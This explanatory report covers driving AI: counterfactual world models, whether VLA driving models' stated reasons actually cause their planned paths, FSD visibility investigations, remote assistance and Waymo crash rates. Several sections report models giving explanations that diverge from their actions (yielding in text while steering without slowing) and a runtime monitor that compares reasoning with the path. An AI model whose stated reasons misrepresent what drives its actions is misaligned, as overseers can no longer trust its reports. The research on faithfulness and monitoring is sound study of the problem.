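DrivingWorld's score probably overstates its ability, because the specialised driving models received the car's path or position over time as an input, while the general video models got only a first image and a written description. A model that receives the path of a car braking on ice doesn't have to work out how far the car will slide. The measurements are also rough, since even the reference videos scored only between 0.71 and 0.90 out of 1 on the physics tests. None of the 12 models tested came from Waymo or Wayve.

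A separate problem is that replaying a drive with a different action can leave out cars that were there the first time. Suppose a car approaches a junction, a red car then pulls out of a side street, and an engineer wants to know what would have happened if the first car had been going faster. The red car would still have pulled out. But the usual method gives the world model only the new action and the images from before the red car appeared, so nothing in the model's input shows that the red car exists. The model generates a plausible future in which the side street may well stay empty.

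Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 cases in a simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action and record what would have happened. They scored each model's video from 0, if it matched a run without the other vehicle's manoeuvre, to 1, if it matched the correct run. Vista averaged 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31, so their videos were, on average, closer to the run without the manoeuvre. When the researchers also gave the models the later camera footage, shifted to the new viewpoint, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

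No driver could have predicted the red car from those images either, so this is not really a failure of prediction. The mistake is to treat the result as showing what would have happened on that particular drive. If a company used the method to check whether its car could safely have kept going, the simulation might leave out the vehicle that made giving way necessary. Zhang and colleagues mention Waymo's replays but didn't test them. Waymo's model lets engineers specify where other road users go, so they could put the red car back in.

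The test covered only the first second after the change of action, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so it couldn't show whether a model predicts how other drivers will react. A planner needs those predictions when it edges out around a parked van. Ordinary recordings can't show whether a model makes them correctly, because each recording contains only one action, usually a sensible one, and its result. *BranchDrive* (2026) partly addresses this with a dataset that follows several different actions from the same moment, but it can check a model's predictions only against simulated outcomes.

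## Whether a driving model's stated reasons explain its actions

To find out why a planner slowed down, researchers usually have to edit the scene or probe the planner's internal activity. Some newer models also output a reason in plain English along with the path, such as "slow down because a cyclist is about to pass the parked van." This reason explains the action only if the cyclist actually contributed to the model's decision to slow down.

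### Models that output words and a path

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and produces both text and a driving plan. It is usually a vision-language model that engineers have trained further on recorded driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a leading example, which converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units of data a language model processes. The language model generates a short reason and then a compressed version of the path, which another network turns into a smooth path for about the next six seconds. Each output can depend on everything before it, so the path may depend on the stated reason, but it may also depend directly on the images.

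Developers hope that language will help driving models handle rare situations. Driving recordings contain few fallen trees, but a model trained on internet text and pictures has plenty of information about them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model could respond to a tree blocking its lane. It could determine that the next lane is clear and that the dashed centre line permits crossing, then plan a lane change without having learned from a recording of that exact situation.

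Much of the older training text was unsuitable for teaching a model to explain its actions. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, some of it gave vague advice to be cautious, some cited sunny weather as a cause, and some referred to events that happened after the driver's decision. NVIDIA built a new dataset in which each reason links something visible to a specific driving decision.

When NVIDIA released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use in August 2026, it also said that the model's outputs, including its reasoning, would help developers verify driving decisions, according to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型* (2026).

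### When the words and the path disagree

Foutter and colleagues edited a real driving scene to put a cyclist in the road. Two models gave sensible explanations but planned the wrong manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, generated text stating that the car would yield, but its planned path steered without slowing down. The other model's text called for slowing down, but its planned speed increased.

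A driving model can also plan well when its text calls for the wrong manoeuvre. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 samples of recorded traffic. In one test, they replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model produce a path. Its closed-loop score was 92.2 out of 100, compared with 92.4 when it used its own text.

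An explanation is faithful if the stated reason is among the causes of the action. If a model's stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, removing the cyclist should change the model's path, unless there is something else to slow down for. An explanation can be faithful even if the reason is a bad one, for example when a planner brakes for a mailbox and its text correctly identifies the mailbox as the reason.

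The cyclist might cause the car to slow down, or the sentence about the cyclist might, and the difference matters for the tests. A person who brakes and then says "there was a cyclist" gives a true explanation, even though the words came too late to affect the braking. A model could work the same way. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features.

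When a driving model says it braked for a cyclist, researchers can alter the images to test whether the cyclist affected the braking, and alter the text to see if the stated reason did too. An investigator who wants to know why the car braked only needs the cyclist to have had an effect. A developer who expects reasoning in words to improve the driving also needs the stated reason to have had one.

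### Altering the images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced an early test of this sort, DriveBench, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They asked 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes after degrading the images in 15 ways, such as adding fog or simulating a broken camera. Most of the models did about as well as before, although people did much worse with the degraded images.

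The researchers then replaced the images with black rectangles. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, its accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.5%. It could guess well without the images because the questions stated which camera an object appeared in and where, and "going ahead" is a good guess for most traffic. The largest version of Qwen2-VL guessed less well, falling from 60.0% to 23.5%.

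DriveBench tested models' answers to questions rather than their driving, so it is mainly evidence about representational understanding. A correct answer about a pedestrian is poor evidence that a model tracks the pedestrian if the model gives the same answer without pictures. The models are also old now, and only two of the 12 were specialised for driving.

Recent driving models do better on this point. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 104 to 164 cases each. They erased the object that a model had given as its reason from the video, along with the object's shadow and reflections. The models' new text consistently left out the erased object, so their text did depend on what was in front of the car.

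The path didn't always change to match the edited text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original text called for a nudge right because of a stopped truck. The edited text called for a nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. This is evidence against causal understanding in that scene, though the researchers found such mismatches by inspection and don't say how common they were.

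### Altering the question

Testers can also leave the images unchanged and ask what would happen if something in the scene were different. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the things in a scene by their effect on the car. Suppose a car is crossing a junction on a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and another car is parked nearby. The light is "active", because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is "dormant", because the car should act differently if the pedestrian stepped into the road, and the parked car is a "distractor". A typical question is whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

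The benchmark has 7,285 such questions, plus reference paths for 1,000 of the altered situations. The best of the 13 models tested, ten of which were built for driving, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Four models scored below 45.8%, the score expected from random guessing. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may explain some of the scores below chance.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites CausalDriveBench as showing that answering causal questions correctly is uncorrelated with producing accurate paths. CausalDriveBench does report this, with a correlation of −0.1 between a model's share of correct answers and its average path error. The scores published for the 13 models give the same figure.

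The comparison between models' answers and their path errors is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only 13 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The path errors come from open-loop tests on nuScenes, where a small network with no camera input once did very well. Comparing models also can't show whether a particular model plans better in the scenes it answers correctly, which is what we want to know.

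The altered situations test the path more directly. When the question changed the scene, some models' paths hardly changed, some swerved wildly, and others defaulted to stopping. According to Chembu and colleagues, only WiseAD adjusted its paths in proportion to the change. But the question altered the scene only in words, so a planner given a question about an imagined red light still had images of a green one. A passenger would usually want the planner to follow the cameras and ignore the words.

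Training a model to drive can damage the general knowledge that developers hoped to use. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language component. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its general counterpart. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to training rewards. The losses were smallest where training rewarded correct answers separately from good driving paths.

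### Altering the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues also edited the text itself. They rewrote the decision in it, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. In a separate check, they took the cases in which a model's own text committed it to left or right and recorded which side the path ended on. These are the results for three models on the same collection of real driving events:

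| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Extra movement after rewriting the decision | Extra movement after deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 0.67 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | Less than 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's explanations nearly always agree with its actions, but changing what the explanations say affects the actions less than deleting the explanations does. The agreement probably comes from something that affects both, such as the route instruction. Anyone who checked only whether the explanations matched the path would rate them as excellent.

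The text from Alpamayo-1.5 has more influence when someone rewrites it, but the unedited text predicts the car's direction no better than chance. This may be partly an artefact, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of where it was pointing. The last column is harder to explain this way. Deleting the text moved the path no further than rewording it, so the model would have planned almost the same path without giving any reason.

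Manalu and colleagues call the link between words and actions weak, because even the largest effect of changing the text's meaning was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison seems harsh, since a planner with no cameras may go metres off course, whereas nudging right instead of left is a small movement. Their measure also records how far the path moved but not whether it moved in the direction the new text called for.

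Chembu and colleagues found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tested only one scene. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect using 349 driving events, so their result is more reliable.

A planner may sometimes be right to ignore its own text. If someone inserts "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is in the road, ignoring the sentence is the safe response. A planner that ignores false text can therefore still drive well, and even have causal understanding, as long as the pedestrian still affects its planned path.

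Song and colleagues' models fail that condition too. A version trained without images scored 92.5 in closed-loop tests, about the same as the full model. Removing the car's speed, past positions and navigation instructions cut the score to 79.2. The models were relying on the car's motion, as planners without language have done. When the researchers mirrored the car's past positions from left to right, one model reasoned correctly about a turn in one direction but produced a path in the other in every sample they inspected.

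### Training models to consider what might have happened

If a model's stated reasons have so little connection to its actions, better reasoning might strengthen that connection. Hayeon Oh and Donghwan Lee tested this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026). They trained five vision-language models on videos of road accidents and ordinary driving. Each model learned to state whether there was an accident, describe the scene, and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. A second version of each model also had to reason about the past before choosing, with statements such as "if that car had not pulled out, there would have been no collision".

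The extra reasoning made the models more cautious. One of them, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, chose to stop in 46% of the cases that called for it, up from 22%. But where keeping its speed was correct, its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. In videos with no accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%. Further training with reinforcement learning didn't remove the bias.

Oh and Lee then hid parts of the video to find out what the decisions depended on. People changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. The Qwen model with the extra reasoning changed 52% of its decisions when that object was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 52% when a patch of background was hidden. The extra reasoning also didn't focus the model's visual attention any better on the cause.

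This is good evidence that the training taught the models caution rather than causal understanding. The masking test is slightly less decisive than it looks, because a model that changes half its decisions when a patch of background is masked is so unstable that the test could miss a modest real effect. The models were also fairly small, with at most seven billion parameters, and none was a specialised driving system.

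In a separate experiment, Oh and Lee used OmniDrive, an existing dataset based on nuScenes, to compare models trained with and without counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would happen if something were different. The models trained with it planned straighter paths. In recordings where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, 19% of the paths planned by models without this training also moved that far, compared with under 6% for models with it. Most driving in the dataset is straight ahead, so a planner that rarely moves sideways can still have a low average error. This may explain some of the improvements that other researchers have credited to counterfactual reasoning.

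### Whether reasoning in words improves driving

The best evidence for verbal reasoning comes from developers. *Alpamayo-R1* compared NVIDIA's reasoning model with a version that produced only a path. The reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. NVIDIA also drove it on city streets, where it produced a plan in 99 milliseconds, the time a car at 30 mph takes to travel about 1.3 metres. The road tests show that the model is fast enough to use, but not that the reasoning made it safer.

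NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes the company's later work on fitting such models into a car's limited computing power. *英伟达博客发声* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 on the resulting model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, gives a closed-loop improvement of 48.9%. To count as evidence for verbal reasoning, such an improvement must be measured against a model that differs only in the text.

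These results concern behavioural understanding, and the simulated gains are large enough to take seriously, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful. Learning to write reasons could improve a network's internal representation of traffic, and therefore the path it plans, even if the text had no effect during the drive. Foutter and colleagues, one of whom is an NVIDIA researcher, found signs of this when they compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasoning didn't, or when it had little to do with the scene.

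A driving model can also get good results without verbal reasoning. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only planner with 68 million parameters scored higher in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the latter of which has about ten billion parameters. KE:SAI trained its planner in less than a day on eight processors, whereas NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected driving. Verbal reasoning may still help in situations that the simulator rarely includes, which is where developers expect it to.

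Foutter and colleagues tried to get that advantage by rewarding a planner for consistency between the scene, each step of its reasoning, and its path. They tested it on 66 scenes with inserted hazards, such as fires and oncoming vehicles. Its words and path were both appropriate in about five scenes, compared with about three for Alpamayo-1.5, a ratio of 1.6. Judged by path alone, it responded appropriately in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the same planner trained only for accurate paths. The benefit of rewarding consistency is therefore plausible but small, and the tests were open-loop.

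Even when a model's explanation is unfaithful, a mismatch between it and the planned path might be a useful warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies software that checks, during a drive, whether the path matches the stated reasoning. This is difficult because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a cyclist to yield to, while the path is a list of coordinates. A working monitor could have caught the plan that included yielding to the cyclist in its reasoning but didn't slow the car. It would not help with a model like AutoVLA, whose path usually matches its stated reasoning without being determined by it.

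## Poor visibility, handovers and remote help

A monitor that compares a planner's stated reasons with its path can catch one kind of mistake during a drive. Most driving systems don't output reasons, but all of them have limits, and a car is much safer if its software can detect when it has reached one. This ability is separate from driving skill, so a learner might pull over when fog comes down while a rally driver carries on at 60 mph.

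### Recognising a limit

The most familiar limit is uncertainty about an object. For example, the software might rate something in the lane 55% likely to be a plastic bag and 45% likely to be a rock. An unfamiliar situation is harder to detect, because the software may have no category for what is ahead, such as a lorry on its side with melons rolling across three lanes. A degraded sensor can produce poor data even when the road is ordinary. Low sun can wash out half of a camera's image, and fog or dust can hide everything more than a few car lengths away.

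A car that doesn't detect that its camera is degraded will underestimate the chance that something is ahead when the camera detects nothing. Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead once in every 1,000 checks, and the camera detects 99.9% of such vehicles in clear air but only 20% in fog. If it detects nothing in clear air, the chance that a vehicle is there anyway is about one in a million. In fog, the chance is about one in 1,250. The output is the same in both cases, so the software has to account for the fog separately.

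Networks can also be confidently wrong. A typical classifier gives each category a score, z, then divides e^z for that category by the sum of e^z for all categories to get a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so if the only categories are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, the software has to split 100% among those three even when the object is an escaped horse. One category may get most of it. With two categories, scores of 2 and 0 give the first one 88%, while scores of 6 and 0 give it 99.8%.

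An unfamiliar object can get an extreme score if it exaggerates the features that separated the categories in training. A three-metre photograph of a runner on the back of a lorry might score higher as a pedestrian than any real pedestrian. The percentage a network reports compares the known categories with each other and doesn't measure how closely the input resembles the training data. Fog might mislead a network in a similar way if a smooth, pale patch ahead of the car was nearly always empty road in the training recordings.

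To detect unfamiliar situations, engineers can train several networks separately and treat differences in their outputs as a warning, or measure how far a network's internal activity is from anything in training. But networks trained on the same recordings may have learned the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. Degraded camera images should be easier to detect, because glare and fog leave traces in them. A car with radar or lidar can also check whether those sensors detect objects that the camera has missed.

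Once the software detects that it has reached a limit, the car can slow down, stop, request remote advice or hand over to a person. Stopping is dangerous on a fast road. Advice takes seconds to arrive and needs a working connection. A handover needs somebody who is ready to drive, and the car keeps moving while that person reacts. If visibility is 40 metres and the car brakes at 7 m/s², software that reacts in half a second can stop the car in time from about 45 mph. If the software instead alerts a driver who takes two and a half seconds to react, the highest safe speed is about 27 mph.

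### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must take over when it reaches a limit. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal.

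In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes the agency found through Tesla's responses, the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software apparently treated an absence of detections as an empty road, which is the mistake that the fog calculation describes.

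Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect degraded images. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and started work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the effect of glare. That could work where the camera still receives usable light from the road, but it is less promising for thick fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the camera. In March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the technique or which cars had it.

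The agency upgraded the case that month to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that usually comes before a recall. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related, according to its opening document (NHTSA (2026)). Tesla did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026).

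In July, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result since.

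Tesla may have had a reasonable motive for the quieter alert, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen won't notice a yellow message, and that driver needs the warning most.

Nine crashes is a small number for a fleet of this size, but NHTSA thinks some may be missing from the count. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

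### Red lights and opposing lanes

A second investigation concerns FSD breaking traffic laws in ways a driver may not expect. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened the case in October 2025, lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most, the car ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation, and in at least some of those six, the car had come to a complete stop first.

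Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so at least part of the problem seems to have been reproducible. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA doesn't specify whether the company changed how FSD interprets traffic lights or only how it handles that junction.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Even a driver who is watching may be unable to intervene in time. For example, a driver waiting at a red light can't tell that the software is about to move the car. If FSD accelerates or swings into the opposite lane without warning, the driver has only a second or so to react.

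Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla didn't immediately comment on this investigation either, though the company issued an FSD update the same week. The case was still open in March 2026, and Electrek counted three concurrent NHTSA investigations of FSD.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further cases from federal filings, with much of the detail redacted. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver assistance, so these reports can't all be treated as evidence against FSD.

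A crash with driver assistance on isn't necessarily the software's fault. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver in a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her Texas home had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

### Why people supervise reliable systems badly

The operator in Uber's Tempe crash was streaming a television show. Experiments suggest that poor supervision is a problem of limited human attention as well as discipline. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

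Drivers who are watching the road may also fail to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track. At the end, the car approached a stationary vehicle or a bag in its lane and didn't avoid it. Twenty-one people crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but many of them had apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

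That expectation is reasonable for someone who has watched a system get thousands of situations right, so better software can lead drivers to supervise it less carefully. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver catches 99.9% of them, so that one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. An update then makes mistakes 100 times rarer. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year now faces about one a year, and if such drivers catch only 90% of them, one still goes uncaught every 100,000 miles.

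A company's statements also shape drivers' expectations. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked about texting while FSD was driving, Musk replied that this was allowed "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Tesla does state, in a footnote to the slogan "Drives for You" on its website, that FSD requires active supervision.

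A car can monitor the driver's eyes and sound an alarm when they wander. This should help with distraction, but Victor's results suggest that it won't be much help to a driver who is looking at a stopped lorry and waiting for the car to brake.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over if the software can't handle a situation. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

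In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. The agency's file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner supported the allegation with three links to videos.

Tesla reports crashes separately under NHTSA's standing order, so the absence of crashes from that file doesn't mean that the robotaxis have had none. Because those reports don't have to include mileage, even a full count would be weak evidence of how safe the robotaxis are.

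### How a car gets remote help

When nobody in the car can take over, help has to come from elsewhere. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies are the most detailed public account of how remote assistance works.

In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If no assistant answers, the truck should still make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's assistants can suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposed.

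Tesla goes further, saying in its reply to Markey that its operators can drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. A remote operator could therefore cause a low-speed crash that would look like a software failure in a simple count of crashes.

Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars but don't steer them. Waymo says in its reply that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if the software could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who may be asked simply whether the car is clean or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The answer takes seconds on average, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers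 and can reject an assistant's advice.

A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and emergency services. The team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock can provide at most about 42 million seconds of help a week, or less than two minutes per ride. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars most of the time, but each ride could still include several short requests.

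### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

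Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

A small excess of requests can create a long queue. If the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 70, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting about five minutes each. On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are mostly unrelated, so the total is fairly easy to predict and staff for, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help for the same reason.

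Smith noted that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistants may need to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

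If Waymo's account is right, its cars requested help with something they could usually do unaided, whereas Tesla's software carried on in fog when it should have recognised a limit. But the 7,000 successful crossings are hard to assess, because Waymo didn't say how many cars got stuck or how many of the successes came after an assistant's confirmation. Its account also doesn't cover the mobile networks. A car that loses its connection is supposed to find a suitable place to pull over, not stop in the middle of a junction.

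Waymo said the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and no longer suited a fleet of its size. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but other emergencies could produce a rush of requests too. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

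### What the Senate inquiry found

All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry refused to say how often their cars receive human help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, calls this information critical for judging how autonomous the cars are. Waymo said that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its software performs, since most requests resolve themselves, and that the details are trade secrets. If most requests do resolve themselves, that is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what the car did.

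The report also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The median one-way signal delay is 250 milliseconds for overseas centres and 150 for American ones. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

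A delay of a tenth of a second is a weak objection to remote assistance, because an assistant needs several seconds to read and answer a question. Delay would matter much more for Tesla's operators, who can drive the car, but Tesla didn't disclose its delays. Licensing is a better objection, since traffic rules differ between countries, although Waymo says it trains its overseas assistants on local road rules. An assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, so moving every job to the United States wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

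That incident supports the report's most serious criticism. The companies all assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, yet the car in Austin followed such advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance.

### Whether needing help shows a lack of understanding

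Markey's office argues that frequent help from assistants would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. A reader could easily conclude from this that a car doesn't understand the road if it needs a person to interpret it.

One reply is that competent drivers ask for help too. If a driver finds a road closed by an unmarked barrier and asks a worker whether it is safe to go around, we wouldn't conclude that the driver doesn't understand roads, and we would worry more about a driver who never asked.

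But a competent driver rarely asks a stranger for confirmation at a dark traffic light. The reply works only if the cars ask for help mainly when they would probably make a mistake without it.

Waymo probably has the data to test whether its software recognises its limits. When the software settles a question before a remote assistant answers, its decision is independent of the advice. If the assistant answers anyway, Waymo could compare the two answers and check which was right. It could then compare the software's error rate in those situations with its error rate when the car made no request. If the rates were similar, the requests would be little better than random. If the cars made far more mistakes when they asked for help, the software would be good at recognising its limits, even though it couldn't reliably resolve those situations itself.

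Publishing only the number of requests for help could encourage a company to make its software request help less readily. The figure would improve quickly and the cars would appear more autonomous, but one might then drive into fog when it should have requested help.

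## What crash rates show and what they leave out

Many people think regulators should judge driverless cars by the injuries they cause, since an injured pedestrian is much harder to hide than a request for remote help. They also argue that if the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, it doesn't matter whether the software understands the road. Patients were right to take aspirin during the roughly 70 years when doctors prescribed it without anyone knowing how it relieves pain.

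Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the number of deaths that human drivers cause.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars, at least, injure fewer people than human drivers do. It is less clear how well their record predicts how they will perform with new software and on new roads.

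### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares how many crashes these cars had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused.

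| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
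| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate, because they come from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

Crash rates matter more than crash counts for a growing fleet. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell.

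### How Waymo matches the human benchmark

Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so any comparison with human drivers depends heavily on location. Waymo calculates these rates from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It leaves out freeways and includes only passenger vehicles.

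Severity is harder to match. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about those. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which people are more likely to report.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to about 74%. The comparison of airbag crashes has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction.

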